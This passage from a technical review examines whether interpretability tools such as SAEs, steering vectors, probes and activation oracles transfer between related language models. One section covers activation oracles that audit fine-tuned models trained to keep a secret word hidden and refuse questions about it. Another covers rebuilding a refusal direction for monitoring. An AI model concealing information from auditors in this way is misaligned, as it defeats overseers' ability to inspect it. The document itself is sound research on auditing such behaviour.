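|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 58% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 70% | 21% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 58% | 36% | 58% |
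| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% | 28% | 69% |

Accuracy depends mainly on the source model. Qwen2.5 7B gets 68% through the head of Gemma 3 270M, a model that does no better than guessing by itself. This is expected, since the source does all the computing and the target contributes a single matrix. The task also tolerates errors in the map, which only has to put the scores of four letters in the right order. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A later experiment with the same Llama and Qwen models gave 58% instead of 48% for Llama through Qwen's head.

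Writing whole answers is harder, because each wrong token becomes part of the source model's next input. On 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, two AI judges scored Qwen2.5 7B with Llama 3 8B's head at 4.5 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for Llama alone. The best pair, Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen2.5 14B's head, scored 4.7. Human raters ranked the models in the same order, giving good stitched pairs 3.0 out of 5 and strong single models 4.5.

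Across 23 pairs of larger models, the judges' scores correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers put the same token in the same position. Some relation is to be expected, because a final hidden state is specialised for predicting the source model's own next token, and if the target model splits text differently, its head has to predict a different token.

The correlation is less informative than its size suggests, though. Gorbett and Jana list scores for 18 of the larger pairs, which form two groups, one with match rates above 0.6 and the other below 0.25. All six pairs in the low group have Gemma 3 or Mistral 7B as the target, so the data can't separate the effect of a bad tokenizer match from that of a target that is difficult for some other reason. Scores also depend on direction, although the match rate is the same both ways. Mistral-Nemo through Qwen2.5 14B's head scored 4.1,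 while the reverse scored 1.9.

Sources under 4 billion parameters did badly everywhere. Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.8 through the head of Llama 3 8B, even though the two share a tokenizer, and Gemma 3 270M scored 1.1 through the head of Gemma 3 27B. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the small models' limited capacity. But Gemma 3 270M scores 3.4 through its own head, so its final states contain enough information for much better text than the stitch produces. The map must lose some of that information, perhaps because least squares shrinks every component of the target's state that a weak source predicts poorly. The small sources Gorbett and Jana list have about a billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest successful one has 4 billion, so the threshold could lie anywhere in between.

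Gorbett and Jana ran a related test on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using a classifier in place of the output head. With the map fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews, the classifier sorted news by topic with 71–86% accuracy, against 92–93% on the target's own embeddings. The gap was much wider for sorting questions by type, at 58–66% against 95–97%. Adding 128 examples from the task to the fit raised accuracy to 88–89% on news and 81–87% on questions. They read this as a relation between the models that is largely independent of the task, which seems generous given the result on questions.

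### Does compatibility appear only at the end?

Gorbett and Jana also stitched Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at six depths. Maps fitted a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through gave 0% on MMLU in both directions. At the last layer, accuracy was 70% for Qwen into Llama and 58% for Llama into Qwen. One layer earlier, it was 67% and 0% respectively. They concluded that linear compatibility is confined to the last one or two layers, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' results from stitching at middle layers.

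The two results don't conflict, because the experiments measured different things. In the halfway test from Llama to Qwen, the map used Llama's state after layer 16 to predict Qwen's state after layer 14. Qwen's output head then read that prediction directly and, judging by the description, Qwen's other 14 layers never ran. An output head is built to read final states, so it would probably have failed on Qwen's own state after layer 14 as well, but Gorbett and Jana don't report testing this. The scores of zero also suggest that the output head couldn't read the state. Answering with random letters would score about 25%, but these stitched models produced fragments of rare words and no letters at all. Chen and colleagues did run the target's remaining layers.

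Gorbett and Jana also do not show how well their middle-layer maps fit. They report a residual of about $10^{-12}$ and take it to mean that the maps fit the training pairs perfectly. But fitting 1.55 million token pairs perfectly with only about 4,000 adjustable numbers for each target coordinate would require an exact linear relation between the two models' hidden states. The residual more likely measures how accurately the software solved the regression equations.

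Kotama and colleagues ran the missing control on a different pair, Pythia and RWKV. When they stopped Pythia after 5 of its 32 layers and applied its own output head to the hidden state, accuracy on ARC-Easy was 26.8%, about what guessing gives. When they mapped the same state into RWKV and ran RWKV's remaining 27 layers, accuracy was 62.2%. Pythia alone scores 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%. Their other comparisons imply that Pythia's head gets about 41% after 17 layers and 58% after 25. The layers that normally come next may thus be able to use a hidden state that the output head can't decode into correct answers.

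Their main map was a small nonlinear network, but they also tried a plain affine map at each depth:

| Layers of the first model | Pythia into RWKV, nonlinear | Pythia into RWKV, affine | RWKV into Pythia, nonlinear | RWKV into Pythia, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 41.9% |
| 9 | 57.3% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| 17 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 34.8% |
| 25 | 59.6% | 59.2% | 47.0% | 39.4% |

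The affine map from Pythia to RWKV did almost as well as the nonlinear one at every depth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models are linearly compatible only at the end of the network. The affine map from RWKV to Pythia did much worse.

This pair is favourable because the models share a tokenizer, width, number of layers and pretraining corpus, and differ mainly in architecture. Llama and Qwen have similar architectures but different tokenizers and training data, so a middle-layer stitch between them might work less well, even if the receiving model's remaining layers ran.

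Multiple-choice questions also make the stitched models look better than they are. On Wikipedia text, RWKV alone has a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.3. When Pythia supplied the first five layers, perplexity rose to 45.0 with the nonlinear map, which Kotama and colleagues had trained only on instruction data, and to 21.7 with an affine map fitted on Wikipedia text. With the affine map, the loss rose by 0.65, which is within the range of 0.31 to 0.92 for the upward stitches of Chen and colleagues. The texts and depths differ, so the comparison is rough, but stitching across architectures doesn't seem to raise the loss much more than stitching across sizes.

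### Shared content or a flexible map

A stitch can work even when the two networks learned unrelated tasks. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one image classifier to name background colours in images without digits, and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, training the stitch on colour-only images to output the digit assigned to each colour. The combined network scored 100%, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The stitch also worked when they replaced the colour network with ten random vectors, one per class, plus noise.

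A stitch trained on labels needs only to move each of ten clusters to a place that the receiving network labels correctly, regardless of what the clusters originally meant. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues had already suspected something similar in *Model Stitching* (2023), when they found that late layers of small image networks stitch well into much earlier ones. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares training the stitch on the task with training it to reproduce the receiver's own states. Task training can produce states unlike any that normally occur in the receiver, and so can make distant layers look similar.

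This objection applies less to the language-model studies. Chen and colleagues fit their maps to the target's states, as do Gorbett and Jana, and Kotama and colleagues train theirs to bring the two models' states together. A next token also has tens of thousands of possible values instead of ten. When Kotama and colleagues shuffled which token went with which, the share of variance their map predicted fell from 0.56 to −0.59, so the map depends on a real correspondence between the models' states.

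But that correspondence could be fairly trivial. Both models read the same text, and a hidden state usually encodes the current token. A map that recovered only tokens and their positions would give the target something close to its usual input, and the target could compute the rest. Kotama and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated meaning from vocabulary, position and syntax. The problem is worst for early stitches, such as the one that leaves RWKV 27 layers to rebuild whatever is missing. The Gemma stitch from 9B into 2B is better evidence, because only six layers of the 2B model remain and the loss rises by just 8%.

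*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes a useful baseline, stitching from a source with random weights, to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. An untrained transformer's hidden states still carry information about which tokens it has read, so only an improvement over this baseline would be evidence that the models share learned content. Chen and colleagues report their losses without such a baseline.

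An affine map can only rearrange what the source already represents linearly, whereas a nonlinear map may do some of the computing itself, so the affine results from Pythia to RWKV are more convincing than the nonlinear results from RWKV to Pythia. More flexible maps don't always work better. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which stitches large vision models, a small nonlinear network generally beat a linear layer, but a more expressive map that let tokens interact often did worse than the small network.

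*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failures reported by Smith and colleagues to what each network ignores. A network that has learned only colour may give a red 3 and a red 7 nearly the same hidden state, while a network that has learned digits gives them different ones. Ordinary stitching does not reveal this if every red image in the test has the same label. For language models, the equivalent check would use pairs of texts that have different hidden states in the target but nearly the same one in the source. The average loss could be low even if there were many such pairs, and a probe that depends on the missing distinction would fail however well the map was fitted.

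## Using a tool unchanged on models from the same base

When two models come from the same checkpoint, the easiest way to transfer a tool from one to the other is to run it unchanged, without fitting a map. Fine-tuning usually leaves the hidden-state coordinates in place, so a direction found in one model often means the same in the other. If the tool performs as well on the second model, the directions it uses have been preserved. The tuned model may still contain concepts that the tool can't detect.

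If fine-tuning adds a concept with its own direction, a base-model SAE has no feature for it. The concept either ends up in the reconstruction error or appears as a mixture of features with other descriptions. Missing the concept may barely increase the total error. If it is active on 1% of tokens and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, an SAE that misses it completely leaves only an additional 0.05% of the total variance unexplained.

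### SAEs on chat models and other fine-tunes

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one SAE on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then swapped them. They replaced the model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, ran the remaining layers and measured the loss on ordinary text:

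| Model | Loss without an SAE | With the base SAE | With the chat SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.51 | 1.63 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.78 |

In the chat model, the base SAE did almost as well as the chat SAE by this measure, though it explained less of the variance (61% against 69%). The chat SAE did noticeably worse in the base model. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, swapping the SAEs worked in both directions.

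These figures exclude tokens whose hidden states have unusually large norms, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and are mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. The swapped SAEs reconstructed these states badly, and the errors spread through the later layers. Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem by training the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's states, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. They did not check whether the adjusted features were still as easy to interpret.

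The swap failed completely on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version had moved unusually far from the base model's weights. Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found a similar contrast when they applied base SAEs to a mathematics fine-tune of Mistral-7B and a Python fine-tune of Gemma 2B:

| Measure | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma, Python |
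|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' hidden states | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained in the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained in the fine-tune | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Loss added by the SAE in the base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss added by the SAE in the fine-tune | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The value of −10.27 means the squared error was about 11 times the error from always guessing the average state. The Gemma fine-tune started from the chat version, so two rounds of training separated it from the base model. The last row shows whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models, which it should be if its old description still applies. About 10% of the sampled Gemma features still correlated above 0.8. Some features may still work even when the dictionary as a whole fails, though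 Kutsyk and colleagues warn that this could be noise.

Comparing cosines takes little work and would have predicted both outcomes, but two fine-tunes are too few to set a threshold.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a broader test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 lines, at three depths in each. They trained the base SAEs on general pretraining text. Switching the input to conversations, while still running the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar text, and including conversations in the SAEs' training data might prevent much of it.

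Native SAEs, trained on the chat models' states for conversations, did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with hardly any loss from transfer. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in its pretraining data. Both Gemma 2 models transferred reasonably well, so the earlier failures were probably specific to the first Gemma generation.

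### When old features become active in new places

Nearly identical hidden states can't fully explain why a base SAE works on a chat model. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same text and found that the cosine between their states was below 0.9 for about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the SAE's reconstruction of the chat state had 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of substituting the base model's state. Of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

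Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. Their results are consistent with this but don't rule out that fine-tuning also adds new concepts. A dictionary of 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate many vectors absent from its training data, including some that represent new concepts.

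They looked more closely at refusal, because chat models learn to decline harmful requests during fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 2B, they took the chat model's average state on harmful instructions and subtracted its average state on harmless ones. They then tried to rebuild this refusal direction from 64 features of the base SAE. In one version they chose the features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model, and in the other they chose them by the same rule in the base model. They tested both reconstructions on the chat model:

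| Result | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five features appeared in both sets, so a monitor that tracked the base model's "harmful request" features would have tracked mostly the wrong ones for the chat model. The base dictionary was still useful, but researchers need to check on the chat model which features matter for a given behaviour.

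Even the better reconstruction accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could lie in base features outside the chosen 64, or in something the dictionary lacks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses crosscoders to look for concepts that emerge in chat tuning.

The text used to train the SAE also matters. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites earlier work that found a refusal feature in SAEs trained on chat data but not in SAEs trained on the Pile, a general text collection. An SAE can therefore lack a feature for a concept the model represents because the SAE's training text rarely involved that concept.

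### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes fewer resources to run. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a newer method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, so it keeps a small weight that acts on a large input. Neither method changes the remaining weights, so the coordinates should stay in place.

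Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the original models' SAEs with SAEs trained on the pruned models. They describe the original SAEs as slightly worse overall. On the attention output of one Gemma layer, however, the original SAE preserved the model's predictions better, scoring 0.852 against 0.824.

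They also pruned the original SAE and propose this as a low-compute substitute for retraining. It scored 0.821 on the same test with a quarter of its weights removed and 0.775 with half removed. The unpruned SAE did better than either, so on this measure pruning makes the SAE smaller without improving its fit to the pruned model.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied published SAEs to pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how much variance the SAEs left unexplained, along with each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

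| Pruning | Gemma 3 1B, unexplained | Gemma 3 1B, perplexity | Gemma 2 2B, unexplained | Gemma 2 2B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 64 | 26.7% | 410 |
| Wanda, 30% | 1.6% | 822 | 28.3% | 489 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 2.4% | 333 | 36.9% | 2,359 |
| Wanda, 50% | 2.4% | 34,020 | 37.3% | 904 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 7.7% | over 1 million | 53.3% | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that the old SAEs remain usable after Wanda pruning of up to 50%. The reconstruction figures for Gemma 3 1B support this, but the pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020, which makes it useless as a language model and leaves little to interpret. At 30% pruning, the SAE fits the Wanda version better than the magnitude version, even though the Wanda version is the worse language model, so reconstruction error is evidently a poor measure of whether the model still works.

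The very low error for Gemma 3 may also reflect how its hidden states are scaled. The published SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained with about 11 active features per token. Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same unpruned model after rescaling every coordinate to equal variance, and these left 36.7% unexplained with 64 active features. A few coordinates probably account for most of the variance in the original hidden states, so an SAE can reach a low error by reconstructing those well while missing much of the rest.

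Gemma 2 2B is a better test of Wanda because its perplexity only about doubled, but its starting perplexity of 410 is suspiciously high. Borobia and colleagues suspect a mismatch in context length. Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of only 53.1 after 50% Wanda pruning, up from 17.7, but they did not test a published SAE on that model.

They also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and counted how many features had a close match in the other model's SAE. In Gemma 3 1B after 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They infer that pruning destroys general features and spares specialised ones.

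A shared random seed could also explain why rare features match across pruning. The comparisons appear to use the same seed for both SAEs, and two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. A rare feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its random starting point in both SAEs and match for that reason alone. Repeating the comparisons with different seeds would test this.

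### Steering vectors between base, instruct and mathematics models

A base SAE can partly adapt to a relative because it can combine its features differently. A steering vector is fixed, so it may be more sensitive to changes in the model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and keeping the model's own weights fixed. They then added one model's vectors to its relatives. In this table, 1 is the gain from the receiving model's own vectors, and 0 is its performance without any:

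| Receiving model | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1 | 0.28 | none |
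| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.74 | 1 | none |

Transfers between base and instruct models kept 54% of the native gain on average, while transfers into or out of a mathematics model kept 25%. In one case, vectors from the 7B mathematics model lowered the 7B instruct model's score by about a third of the amount that the instruct model's own vectors raised it.

In all three model groups, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruct model than in the other direction, just as the Mistral base SAE transferred better than the chat SAE. This may be because an instruct model keeps most of the base model's mechanisms and adds some of its own, so a vector trained on the instruct model may depend on mechanisms the base model lacks.

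The scores are hard to interpret as evidence about shared reasoning because part of the gain comes from simple effects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when it sampled tokens at random from its predictions, and 24.8% when it always took the most likely token. When it sampled with its own vectors, it averaged 42.9%. If Sinii and colleagues also used sampling in the transfer tests, a borrowed vector could recover more than a third of that gain just by making the model's choices less random.

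In another simple effect, a vector trained only at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. Related models with the same vocabulary and a similar output head could easily share this effect. A vector that only sharpens the predictions, without training on mathematics, would be a useful control.

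### Scores for attention heads

Some tools assign a score to each part of a model instead of using a direction. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, fitted a separate probe to each attention head. The probe had to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, given some context, and its accuracy on held-out examples became the head's truth score. They then correlated the scores of matching heads across models:

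| Comparison | Correlation of truth scores |
|---|---|
| Base model and its image-reading descendants, comparable test data | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its image-reading descendants, different test data | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The base models are Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their descendants take images as well as text. Even this large addition to training left most of the pattern intact.

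The near-zero correlation with Mistral is expected, because head numbers don't correspond between models trained separately. Two such models could have equally truthful heads in every layer and still show no correlation. The same objection applies to the weight comparison that Choi and colleagues use as supporting evidence. The average difference was about 0.03 within the Vicuna line and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

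The Mistral result is still useful as a control. If the high scores fell at similar depths in every model, Vicuna's and Mistral's scores would correlate too. They hardly do, so depth alone can't explain the agreement within a line.

The scores may not belong to individual heads. Choi and colleagues describe taking the attention block's output after its final matrix and cutting it into as many equal pieces as there are heads. That matrix mixes the heads, so each piece would be a block of consecutive hidden-state coordinates. If so, the high correlations are direct evidence that the coordinates stayed in place, but weaker evidence about what particular heads do.

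Choi and colleagues used a Procrustes map to align the probe directions of Vicuna and Mistral, to see whether the two families share anything under different coordinates. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They conclude that the families partly share truthfulness but represent it differently. The evidence for this is weak. The map rotates coordinates within each head but still pairs heads by number, so it doesn't solve the numbering problem. They also fitted the map to the receiving model's own probes, then compared the result with scores from those same probes. Repeating the fit with the heads shuffled would show how much of the increase comes from the fitting itself.

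Choi and colleagues also used the scores to change the models' behaviour, by amplifying the output of high-scoring heads and reducing that of low-scoring ones. On a test that asks whether an object is present in a picture, scores borrowed from the base model worked about as well as native ones:

| Model | Accuracy without scores | With base-model scores | With native scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
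| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1% | 87.3% | 87.1% |

The gains are small, but borrowing the base model's scores takes much less computation. Collecting scores on LLaVA-1.5 itself took about 6 times as much computation as collecting them on the base model, and collecting them on LLaVA-NeXT took 22 times as much.

The gain was larger on text questions, but accuracy was still no better than guessing, which would give about 50%. With scores from Llama 2 7B, Vicuna's accuracy at telling right answers from hallucinated ones rose from 38.9% to 48.5%. Choi and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that the share of positive answers rose from roughly 21% to 70%. The scores seem to have had more effect on which answer Vicuna tends to give than on how well it tells the two kinds apart.

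### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They make the oracle by adding a small set of weights to a copy of the model it will read and fine-tuning it. The hidden states go into reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as what secret the model is keeping. Because the oracle has the same base as the models it reads, it can take in their hidden states without a map.

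Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested how well an oracle trained only on the original Qwen3-8B reads fine-tuned versions of that model. They trained 20 versions to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Some versions also learned to refuse direct questions about the word. The oracle then had to name the word from each version's hidden states.

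They also trained oracles on the fine-tuned models, expecting these to be better at reading their own subjects. For models trained only on the clue-giving task, the opposite happened:

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

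A linear probe on the native oracle's own hidden states could still identify the secret word, but the oracle didn't put it in its answer. Removing the extra weights from layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability more than removing them anywhere else.

A likely explanation is that the "leaf" model's states carry a trace of that word throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, but the correct answer is almost never "leaf", so the oracle learns to ignore the trace. Reusing an oracle trained on the base model takes less compute than training a new one, and it may therefore also be safer for auditing a fine-tuned model, although the differences were small for the models that had learned to refuse.

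The oracle could answer correctly using only information that is already in the text. If the model has just written a clue about a leaf, the oracle could reconstruct the clue from the hidden states and infer the word from it, as a human reader would. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore also used prompts that made the model write uninformative text. Recovery remained strong for the clue-giving models, which is better evidence that the oracle can read what fine-tuning added.

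*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and two other complaints from early users, that oracles invent details and give vague answers. Some of the poor results came simply from the oracle favoring one answer. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". Its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" still separated the two classes well, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

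Improving the oracles' training data, feeding in states from several layers and strengthening the inserted signal raised the average score on a new benchmark, adjusted for chance, from 0.24 to 0.44. Using several layers helped most on questions about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base. The improved oracles' answers still frequently contain made-up details.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out such errors. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but this excluded four fifths of the cases.

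## Successive releases of one model line

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies keep models up to date, distinguishes between upgrades that continue from the old weights and upgrades that retrain and inherit only data, pipelines and recipes. Only the first kind carries over the coordinates of the old model's hidden states. Comparing a model with its upgrade is a natural way to study what a shared developer contributes, but each upgrade changes several things at once.

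### What changes in an upgrade

The Qwen line contains three quite different steps. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is Qwen3-4B after further training. Qwen3 came from new pretraining, with a design similar to Qwen2.5's and the same tokenizer, although even the nearest sizes don't match exactly (Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers per hidden state and Qwen3-8B has 4,096). Qwen3.5 has a new architecture and a new tokenizer. Three of every four attention layers now use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of looking back at every token. In *Heirloom*, Chen and colleagues list the changes for four upgrades:

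| Step | Layers | Linear-attention layers | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 to 36 | none | 151,936 in both |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32 to 32 | none | 32,064 to 200,064 |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 28 to 24 | 0 to 18 | 151,936 to 248,320 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 36 to 32 | 0 to 24 | 151,936 to 248,320 |

Even when a new release changes little in design, its training may not have started from the previous release's weights. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) label the step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 as minor, and the 7B models have the same width and vocabulary. But Sweeney's maps, which could only reorder coordinates and flip signs, failed between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models. The maps could have left every coordinate unchanged, which should have worked fairly well if Qwen2.5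 had been trained from Qwen2's weights. Qwen2.5 was therefore probably not trained from those weights, at least at the sizes Sweeney tested.

Behaviour is not a reliable guide either. Sheng and Lu measured the share of an old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, it was 29.1% between Llama 3 and 3.1, another step they call minor, and 29.3% between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The old models answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so some of their correct answers were presumably lucky guesses that any change could upset.

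### Adapters carried across an upgrade

The best evidence on what survives an upgrade concerns personal adapters, not interpretability tools. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film, using the histories of 19 people. Such an adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a small correction to its output:

$$Wh + BAh$$

Here $h$ is the input to the matrix. Each of the 16 rows of $A$ measures the input along one direction, much as a probe does, and each column of $B$ is a direction the adapter can add to the output, like a steering vector. Copying an adapter to a new model therefore tests many directions from the original model at once.

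The table gives the average accuracy on films that were not in the adapters' training data. The generic adapter was trained for the new model on public data, with no data about the user.

| Step | Old model, personal adapter | New model, generic adapter | New model, old adapter's weights | New model, trained on old model's predictions | New model, retrained on user's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
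| Qwen3-4B to 2507 | 58.9% | 44.5% | 51.6% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 43.3% | about 27% (partial copy) | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 38.9% | incompatible | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 46.7% | incompatible | 59.5% | 61.2% |

Across the 2507 refresh, the copied adapter lost accuracy for 18 of the 19 users and changed 23% of the answers the old model had got right. It still beat the generic adapter, keeping about half of the gain that retraining gives over the generic one. The loss is much larger than Sweeney found for tools reused across Qwen2.5 descendants. The adapter changes attention and feed-forward matrices throughout the network, so small mismatches can build up from layer to layer, and the loss therefore doesn't show that the coordinates moved. The refresh also changed the position encoding, which represents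 where each token is in the text, so even this step doesn't isolate the effect of further training.

For Phi, only the attention-output and feed-forward parts of the old adapter still fitted the new model. Copying them changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points over the new model without an adapter. Chen and colleagues also tried LoRASuite, a published method that converts adapter weights from one model to another. It scored 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model without an adapter. They had to write their own implementation, which produced unusually large weight updates, so the low score may be due more to scaling than to a lack of correspondence between the two models. LoRASuite maps weights, and a map fitted to hidden states could do better.

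Carrying over the adapter's behaviour worked on all four steps. The phone runs the old personal model on stored film descriptions, records a probability for each of the 15 tags, and trains a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities. The two models need to share only the tags, so their hidden spaces and vocabularies can differ. When Chen and colleagues used the old model without its personal adapter as the teacher, accuracy on the three generation upgrades was 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's, so most of the benefit came from what that adapter had learned. The stored descriptions are a favourable case, since the old adapter had trained on the same films with their labels. When public film descriptions replaced them, accuracy on those upgrades was 0.5 to 1.9 points below the old personal model's.

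A probe could be transferred in the same way, by scoring unlabelled text with the old model and its probe, then fitting a new probe on the new model's hidden states to reproduce those scores. This needs neither a map nor the original labels, though Chen and colleagues did not try it. It suits concepts that are in the text, such as sentiment, but not a probe that detects when the model is about to answer incorrectly, because the new probe would learn to predict the old model's errors instead of the new model's.

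Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, transfer a change in behaviour across generations. They compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, and calculate how much the training changed the log-probability of each possible next token $a$ after a text $s$:

$$\Delta(a \mid s) = \log \pi^{+}(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

They then train the target to shift its predictions in the same direction, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. When trained with the changes from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which descends from the Qwen2.5 generation, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4 points higher on mathematics than after ordinary distillation from the same model. This is only indirect evidence about hidden states, since two models with unrelated hidden spaces can make the same change to their predictions. The method needs a shared vocabulary, which Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have but Qwen3 and Qwen3.5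 do not.

### Direct measurements between generations

Studies that fit maps between many models tend not to compare successive releases of one model line. Sudakov and colleagues compared seven models, none of which is a newly pretrained successor to another. Sadeghi and Becker used only one model per family, but their probes transferred fairly well between Qwen3.5-9B and the other two models, so the new Qwen architecture doesn't by itself rule out a useful linear map.

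Three studies report a similarity score for successive generations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured debiased CKA at layer 18, using the last token of each of 200 questions. *TokenPrint* measured token overlap, which is less direct, and *Who Built This Model?* (Chen and colleagues) compared only weights.

| Generations compared | Measure | Score | Closer relatives | Unrelated models |
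|---|---|---|---|---|
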